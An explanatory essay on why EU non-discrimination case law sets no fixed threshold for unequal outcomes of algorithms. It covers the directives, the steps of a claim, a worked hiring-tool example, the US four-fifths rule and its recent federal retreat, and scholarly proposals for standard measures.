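# Why EU discrimination case law gives no general threshold for unequal outcomes of algorithms

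## How an indirect discrimination claim works in EU law

In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police force that accepts only recruits who are at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule applies equally to every applicant but excludes a large majority of women. In *Kalliri*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treated a similar height rule as indirect discrimination.

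Software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers can produce different results for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, even if it has no field for sex or ethnicity. Whether such a difference is unlawful depends partly on how large it is, but neither the EU legislature nor the Court of Justice has set a general threshold.

The prohibition of indirect discrimination began with pay. Article 119 of the 1957 Treaty of Rome obliged member states to ensure equal pay for men and women. According to Weerts and colleagues, the motive was commercial, because France already had an equal pay law and the founding states wanted equal conditions of competition on labour costs. Article 119 did not mention part-time workers. In *Bilka* (1986), the Court of Justice considered a company that gave only its full-time staff access to a pension scheme. It held that where disproportionately more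 women than men work part-time, such a scheme discriminates on grounds of sex, unless the employer can explain it by objective factors unrelated to sex. The Amsterdam Treaty of 1999 extended protection to further grounds such as ethnic origin, age and disability, and the legislature then wrote a ban on indirect discrimination into directives covering those grounds.

### The four directives

A directive requires each member state to achieve a result and leaves the state to write the national law that does so. A claimant therefore usually sues an employer or a company under national law, which the judge interprets in light of the directive.

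Four directives matter here. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial and ethnic origin and applies in the widest range of fields. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers four more grounds, but only in working life. For sex, *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) covers goods and services, and *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers employment.

| Directive | Protected grounds | Fields | Definition of indirect discrimination | Burden of proof |
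|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection and healthcare, social advantages, goods and services including housing | Art. 2(2)(b) | Art. 8 |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training | Art. 2(2)(b) | Art. 10 |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services, except education and the content of media and advertising | Art. 2(b) | Art. 9 |
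| 2006/54 | Sex | Work, including pay and occupational pensions | Art. 2(1)(b) | Art. 19 |

The directives don't cover all discrimination, and an algorithm's unequal outcomes can easily fall outside them. A customer can use the directives to challenge a bank's credit-scoring model over ethnic origin or sex, but not over age, religion or disability, because the protection for those grounds applies only in the workplace. None of the four directives covers income or social background. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list of grounds, but claimants can rely on it only where some other EU law already applies, as Tobler (2022) points out in *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, a report for the European Commission. The directives set a minimum, so member states may go further, and some have added grounds.

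### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. A single claimant can establish it by comparison with one other person, who may be hypothetical, without group statistics. The law permits direct discrimination only under written exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement.

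Under Directive 2000/43, indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a given origin "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons". The rule is still lawful if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. The other three directives repeat this formula for their own protected grounds. None of the four contains a percentage, a ratio or a definition of "particular".

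Tobler stresses that indirect discrimination depends on a measure's effect, not the intent behind it. The concept therefore suits automated systems well, because nobody has to prove what a developer intended.

The line between direct and indirect discrimination is not always clear, and the question of a threshold arises only for indirect discrimination. A rule that uses a stand-in for a protected characteristic can count as direct discrimination if the two are inseparable, as pregnancy and sex are. The *Indirect discrimination* chapter of the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* recounts the *CHEZ* case of 2015, in which a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters high up on pylons only in a mainly Roma district. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company did it because of who lived there. If the company acted purely for objective reasons,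 such as meter tampering, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. The Bulgarian judges had to establish the company's reason. The equivalent fact may be hard to establish for a model that has learned its patterns from old data, with no person choosing them.

### The steps of a claim

A case about pilots' height shows how a claim works. The German airline Lufthansa required its pilots to be at least 1.65 metres tall. A woman passed all the tests for pilot training, but the airline rejected her because she was too short. Her claim of indirect sex discrimination reached Germany's Federal Labour Court in 2016.

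The claimant first identifies the contested rule, meaning the provision, criterion or practice under challenge. Here it was the height requirement. The phrase is broad, and with an automated system a claimant might challenge the whole tool, the score an applicant must reach, or a single input such as gaps in a CV. The figures may differ depending on which of these the claimant challenges.

The claimant must next identify the protected group that the rule disadvantages. In the Lufthansa case, that group was women. Tobler reports that, for ethnic origin and religion, the Court of Justice has required a disadvantage to people of a *particular* origin or religion. A claimant who shows only that a rule disadvantages people with foreign roots in general may therefore fail at this step.

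The claimant then compares that group with others whom the rule affects. Under Directive 2006/54 the comparison is with "persons of the other sex", and under Directive 2000/43 it is with "other persons". The comparison population is the set of people among whom the groups are compared. The pilot relied on figures for the general population, in which 44.3% of women and 2.8% of men were shorter than 1.65 metres. Figures for people who had applied to Lufthansa might have been quite different, if only because short people who knew of the rule would not have applied.

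The comparison must show a particular disadvantage. The pilot could prove this easily because women were almost sixteen times as likely as men to be too short. The difference is smaller in most cases, and the Court of Justice has used various phrases to describe how large it must be, without settling on a figure. Claimants do not always need figures. The directives refer to rules that "would put" a group at a disadvantage, so a likely effect can be enough, and recital 15 of Directive 2000/43 allows national rules under which claimants prove indirect discrimination "by any means including on the basis of statistical evidence".

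If the claimant gets this far, the court presumes discrimination, and lawyers speak of a prima facie case. *Proving discrimination* (Mealha, 2026), a set of training slides by a legal adviser at the EU's General Court, divides the claimant's task into showing a protected characteristic, less favourable treatment or effects, and an apparent causal link between them. The link need only be apparent because the claimant must establish facts from which a judge may presume discrimination, which is less than proving it.

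Once the claimant has raised a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the defendant. The Court of Justice developed this rule in two equal pay cases, *Danfoss* (1989) and *Enderby* (1993), so that apparent victims would not lose an effective means of enforcing their rights, and all four directives now contain it. It does not apply in criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts. The rule gives only limited help to people who face an opaque system, because they must still raise the presumption and the defendant usually holds the data. Mealha notes that the directives give claimants no general right of access to such information. However, a defendant's refusal to provide it can count towards the presumption.

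Finally, the defendant may justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. Lufthansa settled and agreed to pay compensation, so it never had to convince the Federal Labour Court that its rule was justified.

Because the steps come in this order, a numerical threshold for "particular disadvantage" would only determine when a defendant has to justify its rule. A rule that exceeded the threshold could still be lawful if the defendant justified it.

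### Who weighs the figures

Individuals cannot take a discrimination claim to the Court of Justice themselves. Their cases reach it by preliminary reference, in which the national court hearing the dispute suspends its proceedings and asks the Court of Justice how to interpret a provision of EU law. After the Court of Justice replies, the national court decides who wins. The parties can suggest a reference, but only the national court can make one.

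The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals* (2016) explain how the Court and national courts divide the work; an updated version has since been announced (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). A national court's reference must concern the interpretation or validity of EU law, not issues of fact. The Court takes the facts of a dispute as the referring court describes them and "does not itself apply EU law to that dispute". It also does not give opinions on general or hypothetical questions, so a software company cannot ask the Court what gap in outcomes would be acceptable.

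National courts establish the statistics, since these are facts. Whether a given gap amounts to a "particular disadvantage" is partly a question of interpretation, and no procedural rule would stop the Court of Justice from setting a threshold, such as a gap of ten percentage points. It is also partly a question of applying the words to a specific workforce or set of applicants, which is the national judge's task. The legislature tended to favour national judges on this question, as recital 15 of both directives of 2000 leaves the assessment of such facts to national bodies, under national rules or practice. The Court has tended to do the same. Mealha lists the assessment of statistical data as a task for the national court, citing the Court's 2020 judgment in *YS*, a case on managers' occupational pensions.

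The drawback is that two national courts could reach different conclusions from the same figures without either contradicting a judgment of the Court of Justice. Member states also have some influence over how their courts decide, because the directives let them adopt rules of evidence that are more favourable to claimants.

A recent Danish case shows how the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law while national courts decide the dispute. Danish housing law designates "transformation areas" using criteria that include a share of "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" above 50% over five years. Residents of Mjølnerparken, an estate in Copenhagen, began a legal challenge in 2020. According to the Court's press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), its judgment of 18 December 2025 clarified which situations under that law may constitute discrimination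 based on ethnic origin. The final decision still lay with the Danish courts, as Al Arabiya English reported in *EU court says Denmark's ethnic-based 'ghetto law' may be discriminatory* (2025).

### One screening tool, several numbers

Suppose a company uses software to decide which applicants get an interview. In one year 1,000 men and 500 women apply. The software selects 300 of the men and 120 of the women.

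| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Selected | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Rejected | 700 | 380 | 1,080 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| Share of all applicants | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Share of those selected | 71% | 29% | 100% |
| Share of those rejected | 65% | 35% | 100% |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, here an interview. The rate is 30% for men (300 of 1,000) and 24% for women (120 of 500), a gap of 6 percentage points. At the men's rate, 150 women would have had an interview, so the gap corresponds to 30 fewer women interviewed.

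Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a selection-rate ratio of 24 / 30 = 0.80, so a woman's chance of an interview was four-fifths of a man's. This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a United States rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. If one fewer woman had been selected, the ratio would have been below the threshold.

The same gap can produce very different ratios. If the software had selected 90% of men and 84% of women, the gap would still be 6 points but the ratio would be 0.93. With 10% of men and 4% of women, the gap would again be 6 points but the ratio would be 0.40. The gap is more useful for judging how many people are affected, and the ratio for judging how much the two groups' chances differ in relative terms. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. The software rejected 76% of women and 70% of men, so women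 were only about 1.09 times as likely to be rejected, which sounds milder than a selection ratio of 0.80. Similarly, in the Lufthansa case, women were nearly sixteen times as likely as men to be too short, while their chance of being tall enough was 57% of men's.

The composition share is the protected group's share of the people whom the rule has disadvantaged, or of those it has advantaged. Women are 380 of the 1,080 people rejected, or 35%, and 120 of the 420 selected, or 29%. These figures mean little unless they are compared with women's 33% share of the applicants. Judges have often used this kind of measure. According to the *Indirect discrimination* chapter, the Court of Justice looks for a particularly large proportion of the protected group among those negatively affected. The company looks safe on that measure, since nearly two-thirds of the people it rejected were men.

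The software looks safe largely because fewer women applied. If 1,000 women and 500 men had applied instead of the reverse, with selection rates still at 24% and 30%, the software would have rejected 760 women and 350 men. Women would then make up 68% of those rejected, even though each woman's chance of selection would be the same as before.

A gap can also arise by chance. If sex had no bearing on selection, a gap of 6 points or more in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time with 1,500 applicants. With a tenth as many applicants, 100 men and 50 women, the software might select 30 men and 12 women. The rates, gap, ratio and composition shares would be the same, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time.

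A rejected woman's lawyer would cite the ratio of 0.80, and the company's lawyer would cite the 35% or the 6 points. All three figures are correct, but the directives do not specify which one counts or how far it must differ from equality before the burden of proof shifts to the company.

### Why people ask for a number

Judges assess one rule at a time, after the harm, and hear the defendant's explanation. Developers must choose among many versions of a model before anyone has used it, and each version has its own error rate and gap between groups. An auditor has to write "pass" or "fail" in a report, and someone thinking of suing wants to know whether a ratio of 0.80 justifies paying a lawyer. Weerts and colleagues imagine a practitioner who asks what value a fairness metric must have for a system to comply with the law, and they warn that the answer will mostly be some version of "it depends".

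On one view, courts are right to decide case by case how much disadvantage is too much and should continue to do so, because the answer depends on the groups, stakes and setting, which only a court can weigh. On the other view, the law should set in advance at least a standard way of measuring disadvantage, and perhaps a fixed cut-off, so that developers can design to it and claimants can rely on it.

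## The case for leaving the threshold to the courts

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, give the fullest defence of letting judges decide how much disadvantage is too much. Under the present approach, which they call "contextual equality", judges settle case by case which groups to compare, what evidence to admit and how large a disparity must be before the defendant has to justify it. They call this flexibility "both intentional and advantageous". They argue that the legislature wrote the directives in very general terms so that member states could adapt them to their own circumstances, and that judges avoid strict cut-offs because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the type of harm, whether a minority bears it, and whether it reflects a systemic injustice in the country concerned.

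Wachter and colleagues also see a danger in having no fixed threshold. A developer who finds no number in the law may choose whichever fairness measure makes their system look best. They warn of "runaway subjectivity" that would shift power towards would-be discriminators. They therefore propose a standard way of reporting disparities, conditional demographic disparity, but set no threshold for it because they want judges to decide what the figures mean.

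### Why the law is not a decision tree

Weerts and colleagues think the common picture of law as a tree of main rules and exceptions does not fit non-discrimination law, though they accept that a programmer could encode some legislation this way. Judges interpret non-discrimination law holistically, and its meaning shifts as society changes. It also serves several purposes, including recognising historical injustice, sharing out jobs and protecting dignity, and identical treatment serves some of these but defeats others. Weerts and colleagues conclude that no single threshold or metric can represent legal compliance.

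Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, meaning that the software wrongly rejects the same proportion of suitable people in each group and wrongly accepts the same proportion of unsuitable ones. If the company's records label as suitable exactly the 300 of 1,000 men and 120 of 500 women whom the screening tool selected, the tool makes no errors for either sex. It then satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity, because it selected 30% of the men and 24% of the women. To match the men's rate, the company would have to interview 150 women, including at least 30 whom its records label unsuitable, and the error rates would then differ. Where the share of suitable people differs between groups, a model can satisfy both metrics only if it predicts no better than chance.

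The right metric depends on why the records favour men. If past managers underrated women, equal error rates measured against those managers' judgements are weak evidence of fairness. If the records are accurate but women had fewer chances to gain the skills, someone has to decide whether the employer or the applicants should bear the burden of that inequality. Weerts and colleagues want developers and lawyers to argue about this openly in each context. A prescribed metric and value would settle the question for every context at once.

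A company could also meet a target unlawfully. If the law required equal selection rates, the company could cut the number of men it interviews to 240, which would give both sexes a rate of 24% but help no woman. Weerts and colleagues point out that some fairness techniques work this way. But the Court of Justice held in *Milkova* that the disadvantaged group should get the favoured group's advantages until new measures restore equal treatment. Lowering the pass mark for women could also be unlawful. In *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, the Court accepted only flexible quotas, and software that adjusts its cut-off automatically to reach a fixed rate might resemble a rigid one.

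These are good reasons not to certify a system as lawful based on one figure, but they are weaker objections to a threshold that only determines when a defendant must justify its rule.

### The "battle of numbers"

Another objection concerns statistical proof. Advocate General Léger, an independent adviser whose opinion did not bind the judges, advised the Court of Justice in *Nolte* (case C-317/93), a German dispute about the exclusion of minor employment from compulsory invalidity and old-age insurance, according to Lexploria's online copy of the judgment, *Inge Nolte v Landesversicherungsanstalt Hannover* (1995). Wachter and colleagues report his warning that requiring statistics could lead to a "battle of numbers", which would favour whichever side could produce convincing figures. They also quote the lawyers Catherine Barnard and Bob Hepple, who feared "faulty statistical and factual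 assumptions" and thought that parties to an individual lawsuit lacked the resources to use the techniques needed for reliable results.

Claimants may also be unable to obtain the figures. According to Wachter and colleagues, the Court of Justice did not require the defendants in *Kelly* and *Meister* to release other people's personal data to help the claimants build their cases.

Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of people, so it is a less neutral cut-off than it might look. On a platform with a million men and a million women, chance would almost never produce a gap of even half a percentage point, yet a gap that size might matter little to any one user. Wachter and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a treatment can have a statistically significant effect too small to help patients. They prefer plain summary figures that show a judge how large the disparity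 is.

Léger's worry is a reason not to make statistics compulsory, but a threshold need not do that if claimants may still prove their case by other means. The open rules also encourage the battle he feared, because each side can now choose its own measure. A prescribed measure would end that dispute, though the parties could still argue over who belongs in the comparison. Léger did not object to numbers as such. In the same opinion, he thought that a rule under which women were 60% of those affected would probably fall short. The *Role of statistics and other data* section of the Handbook on European non-discrimination law refers readers to his opinion for a summary of the Court's case law.

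### Who has the authority to decide

Wachter and colleagues argue that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to decide which groups count and how much disparity is tolerable. This is a claim about values, so case law cannot prove or refute it. It is a persuasive argument against letting a software vendor set the tolerance in code that nobody outside the company has read. It is a much weaker argument for preferring courts to legislators, who have a stronger democratic mandate than judges and could write a numerical threshold into a directive.

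*Seymour-Smith*, a British case, bears on whether the courts left the gap knowingly. British law protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, and fewer women than men met that condition. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, asked the Court of Justice how to judge the disparity. The claimants argued that "anything more than a minimal difference" could be enough where significant statistics covered the entire workforce, according to the House of Lords' later judgment on BAILII, a free database of case law. The Advocate General declined to set a more precise test than the Court's earlier phrases, according to *unfair dismissal less than two years service* by Thompsons, a British trade union law firm. The Court then told the national court to verify whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition, according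 to the text on Lexploria. The Court thus gave no figure, although the question had directly invited one. Wachter and colleagues infer that it did so out of respect for context, which is plausible.

The most serious drawback of this arrangement is uneven protection, because the threshold is left to the courts of 27 countries. Wachter and colleagues contrast the Swedish Labour Court, which accepted that a Swedish-language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, with the Court of Justice in *Jyske Finans*, which refused to treat birth outside the EU as a sign of ethnic origin. The Swedish employer still won because its requirement was justified. Wachter and colleagues regard such differences as the expected result of legislating by directive, which is a fair defence where a state goes beyond the EU minimum. Tobler notes that some national definitions omit the requirement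 of a "particular" religion or origin, which may help claimants.

The case for leaving the threshold to the courts is weaker where judges hardly use the concept of indirect discrimination. The European Commission found that national courts had limited awareness of the concept and made limited use of it, and Tobler's survey of the member states confirmed this. A numerical threshold would give judges who rarely see such claims a starting point, though it would not make up for their limited knowledge of the law.

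### How much harms differ

Wachter and colleagues divide a "particular disadvantage" into the nature of the harm, its severity for each person, and its significance, meaning how many members of the protected group suffer it compared with others. Significance generally matters more than severity, so a minor harm that falls on many people can qualify. Algorithms can cause a very wide range of harms. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2018 study for the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that uses of AI are too varied for one set of rules, because sectors differ in their values and problems.

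Harms differ, but it is a value judgement that the law should tolerate a larger gap where less is at stake or where the disadvantaged group is otherwise well off. There is some evidence that courts reason this way. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said that a smaller disparity could count if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. In *YS*, a case on managers' occupational pensions, Advocate General Kokott considered a cut to large pensions that affected mainly men. She attributed the uneven effect to men's higher earnings and their over-representation in management. Since the cut did not worsen the economic inequality between the sexes, she thought any indirect discrimination would need less justification. Under a fixed ratio, that gap would count the same as an equally large one that disadvantaged low-paid women. Still, an Advocate General only advises the Court, and two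 examples are thin evidence that the Court adjusts its standard consistently.

Leaving the threshold to the courts makes the law unpredictable. Wachter and colleagues collect nearly twenty phrases that judges have used for an unlawful disparity, from "more women" to "almost exclusively women", and a developer cannot tell whether these mark different standards or the same one. Weerts and colleagues, who oppose a single threshold, complain that the Court often leaves its thresholds and guiding principles implicit. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from judges not stating their standards, since a judge can weigh a group's history and the stakes of a decision and still write down how much each mattered.

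The variety of harms also does not show that courts must set every threshold, because legislators could set different ones for recruitment software and credit scoring. Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded from this variety that legislators should consider rules for each sector.

### What happens to small groups

Almost everyone in this debate would agree that a small minority deserves as much protection as a large group, but a fixed threshold could deny it that protection. Suppose a rule applies to 10,000 people, of whom 200 belong to a minority, and it excludes all 200 of them along with 10% of everyone else. The minority would make up only 17% of the 1,180 people excluded. A threshold that required the protected group to be most of those excluded would defeat the minority's claim, even though the rule had excluded all of its members.

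Without a fixed cut-off, judges can take into account that a group is a minority. Wachter and colleagues cite *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma children placed in special schools. It was decided by the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. Roma made up 50% to 90% of classes in these schools and about 2% of the general population. In Wachter and colleagues' reading, the court lowered the threshold because the group was a minority.

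A threshold based on selection rates would catch the rule in the example, which selects none of the minority and 90% of everyone else. But in a small group, a single decision can change the ratio sharply. If a tool selects three of ten minority applicants and 30% of the others, the ratio is 1.0. If it selects two of the ten, the ratio is 0.67, well below the American four-fifths mark. A court can look at several years of results, or at the reason for that one decision, before drawing a conclusion.

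Courts have not always used their flexibility in favour of such groups. In *Parris*, an Irish pension scheme denied a man a survivor's pension for his partner because they had not formed a civil partnership before he turned 60, although the law did not allow them to until after that birthday. The Court of Justice held that age and sexual orientation could not combine to produce discrimination if neither did so alone. Wachter et al. and Weerts et al. both criticise the Court's treatment of people who belong to more than one protected group. No threshold, fixed or flexible, would help a claimant whose group the Court did not recognise.

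### Who would game the system

With a cut-off at 0.80, a company could stop improving a tool once it reached 0.81. No EU case can test this prediction directly, but closer evidence comes from how parties already handle the figures. Wachter and colleagues describe a "divide and conquer" defence, in which a company splits the people it has disadvantaged into subgroups too small to exceed the threshold. A firm that hired only white applicants and rejected equal numbers from three ethnic minorities could say that no minority made up more than a third of those rejected. But they present this as a weakness of the tests that judges use now, so it counts against present practice as much as against a fixed number.

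Without an agreed measure, whoever has the data chooses one. The employer in *Bilka*, accused of excluding part-timers from its pension scheme, replied that women received 81.3% of its pensions although they were only 72% of its staff. The Court looked instead at who had been left out. In an internal audit, there is no judge to correct the choice of figure. The owner of a system also makes earlier choices that affect every later statistic. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage before anyone has calculated a selection rate.

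Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They expect that, without regulation, only the companies that control automated systems will have the access and expertise to produce the necessary statistics. Companies could therefore game the test with or without a numerical threshold, but a published threshold would at least let outsiders see what a company had been aiming at.

### Whether existing law is already enough

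Wachter and colleagues defend flexible law but think algorithms undermine the way judges have applied it. Judges could rely on common knowledge, for instance that most part-time workers were women, but nobody has comparable intuitions about how clicks on web pages relate to ethnicity. Judges could also break a complicated system into parts, as a Hungarian equality body did with the policies that made up a public housing system, but many machine-learning models cannot be broken down this way.

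Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, is more confident and finds European equality law "remarkably robust". She argues that most of its gaps predate algorithms, so legislators should reinforce it rather than reform it. An employer's software is a provision, criterion or practice, much as a written test is. A claimant who can show that the software disadvantages her group has a prima facie case without knowing how it works, and an employer who cannot explain the model may be unable to justify using it. Commentators ask whether a proxy must overlap completely with a protected characteristic, or only by 90% or 80%, before its use becomes direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth notes that courts had already struggled with this question in cases without algorithms.

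She is far less optimistic about enforcement. Automation makes outcomes easier to measure, but the people affected rarely see the measurements, and there are still few cases about algorithms. She points out that case law will develop only if claimants bring cases. An uncertain standard gives them a reason not to sue, which is a problem for anyone who wants judges to work out the standard over time.

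Kelly-Lyth is right that the lack of a threshold predates screening software, but it matters more now. Lufthansa had to defend one height rule, whereas a screening tool can produce new selection rates in every recruitment round, and those rates will nearly always differ somewhat between groups. In her account, a claimant has to "show" a disadvantage without knowing how large it must be.

Her own proposal partly supports the other side of the debate. She wants legislation requiring employers to publish information about their algorithmic tools to a specified format and standard, and she quotes the legal scholar Natalie Sheard on the "urgent need for evidentiary standards" for the statistical tests that reveal discrimination. Whoever drafted the format would have to choose which figures to include.

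## The case for a standard measure or a fixed number

People who find case-by-case judgement too uncertain may want either a fixed cut-off or a standard measure. With a fixed cut-off, a court would presume discrimination whenever a selection-rate ratio fell below a set figure, such as 0.80, and the defendant would then have to justify its rule. With a standard measure, the law would prescribe how to calculate a disparity, so both sides would present the same figure, but the judge would still decide whether it was large enough. A cut-off is meaningful only if the law also defines what is being measured. Wachter and colleagues want a standard measure without a cut-off, which is possible because the judge can assess the figure case by case.

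### The four-fifths rule

The best-known fixed number comes from the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company had required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited such requirements even without discriminatory intent.

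In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, joined the Department of Labor, the Department of Justice and the Civil Service Commission in adopting the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. Using a procedure with an adverse impact then counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure by showing, with recognised methods, that it measures something the job requires. The ratio is therefore used at the same stage of a case as a threshold for "particular disadvantage" would be in EU law.

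The agencies never meant 0.8 as a strict limit. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are too small to be reliable. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that the rule had given courts only a rule of thumb. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 without specifying how large the disparity must be, and the EU directives don't specify this either. Under Title VII, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

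Software has made the rule of thumb look more like a legal limit. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact and presents an audit tool that treats any ratio below 0.80 as a failure. Barach tried the tool on American census records, in which 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36 before any model was applied. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the ratio substantially, but not to what Barach calls legal parity. The remaining gap came from characteristics Barach classed as merit, such as education and weekly working hours, which carried some information about the protected groups. The ratio does not determine whether weekly hours should count as merit.

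### The federal retreat since 2025

The American rule is now under threat, largely for reasons unrelated to its arithmetic. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), President Trump issued an executive order in April 2025 directing the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds. The EEOC's chair then asked the department's lawyers whether the agency's reading of Title VII was constitutional.

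The Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that it was not. It argued that the Guidelines make employers liable for unequal results alone, and so push them to take race into account when hiring. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It would also presume that selection procedures are job-related, leaving liability only for "irrational or arbitrary practices". On that reading, a ratio of 0.5 would matter little if the employer could give any plausible business reason for its test.

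The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and former EEOC leaders have disputed it. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and that the department relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate impact provisions still protect applicants whom AI screening tools reject.

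The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines themselves. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but warns that such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, so private claimants could still sue. State agencies could still enforce their own laws, and the other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines. The National Law Review article says courts may keep relying on the Guidelines' validation principles, out of habit and because the principles reflect decades of research.

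The American experience supports some of the claims made for a fixed number in Europe. A number in official guidance led American employers to measure their own results routinely, although this doesn't show that they discriminated less. The law firm Reed Smith lists four-fifths calculations among the compliance work that companies may now be tempted to cut, while warning that legal risk remains despite less federal scrutiny. Congress never put the ratio in the statute, so an agency can try to remove it without a vote in Congress. If the EU wrote a ratio into a directive, its legislature would have to amend the directive to remove it.

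European supporters of a cut-off will find the argument about incentives harder to dismiss. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case. EU law also limits positive action, and software that adjusted its cut-off score to hit a fixed rate could break those limits. Any law that looks at outcomes creates some pressure to adjust results, but a published number makes the adjustment easy to calculate. If the company in the earlier screening example had selected 30% of the men and 117 of its 500 female applicants, its ratio would have been 0.78, and a manager would have known that selecting three more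 women would raise it to 0.80.

### Bringing a ratio into EU law

Among European scholars, Philipp Hacker looked to the American ratio early, in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018). With a fixed ratio, a claimant who had figures for two groups could quickly work out whether the burden of proof would shift, and the company could do the same before it put the system into use. Courts in different member states would also start from the same point, which they don't do now.

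The American agencies use the ratio to protect defendants as well as claimants, since they generally do not treat a ratio above 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A European version could protect claimants only. Below 0.8 the court would presume discrimination, and above 0.8 the claimant could still prove a particular disadvantage by other means. This would meet several objections to a fixed number. A company that stopped improving its software at 0.81 would not be immune from claims, and a judge could still find a smaller gap serious because it had persisted for years or fell on a group with a long history of exclusion. It would also fit the directives, which allow member states to adopt rules of evidence that favour claimants. However, it would give developers less of the certainty they want from a number.

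A one-way ratio would still catch trivial cases. If a tool selects 3% of one group and 4% of another, the ratio is 0.75 but the gap is only one person in a hundred. Someone would have to decide whether the law should also require a minimum gap and a minimum number of people. The Guidelines address this with exceptions for small numbers and practical significance, and each exception leaves part of the decision to a judge.

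Later proposals have tended to favour published figures more than a cut-off. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for containing no quantifiable fairness metrics, and argue that this ambiguity creates a liability risk that would deter investment. They propose a public platform on which companies would post yearly self-assessed audits, with figures for demographic parity, equalised odds and similar metrics, and a flag showing whether outsiders had checked them. They set no threshold and leave the choice of fairness criteria to the platform's user. A company could therefore still choose the metric that makes it look best, although outsiders would see which one it had chosen.

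In their proposal, Teodorescu and colleagues define equalised odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates. Those two rates always add up to 100%, so groups that match on one must match on the other. The definition leaves out unsuitable people whom the software wrongly accepts, which the usual definition covers. If a standards body adopted it, a lender could approve a far larger share of one group's bad risks than of another's and still satisfy the metric.

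### Conditional demographic disparity

The most developed proposal for a standard measure in EU law comes from Wachter and colleagues. It compares the protected group's share of the people who got the favourable outcome (A) with its share of the people who did not (D). Demographic disparity exists if D is larger than A. Wachter and colleagues contrast this with negative dominance, their name for the test they find implicit in much of the case law. Under that test, the protected group must make up more than half of those disadvantaged and less than half of those advantaged (D > 50% > A).

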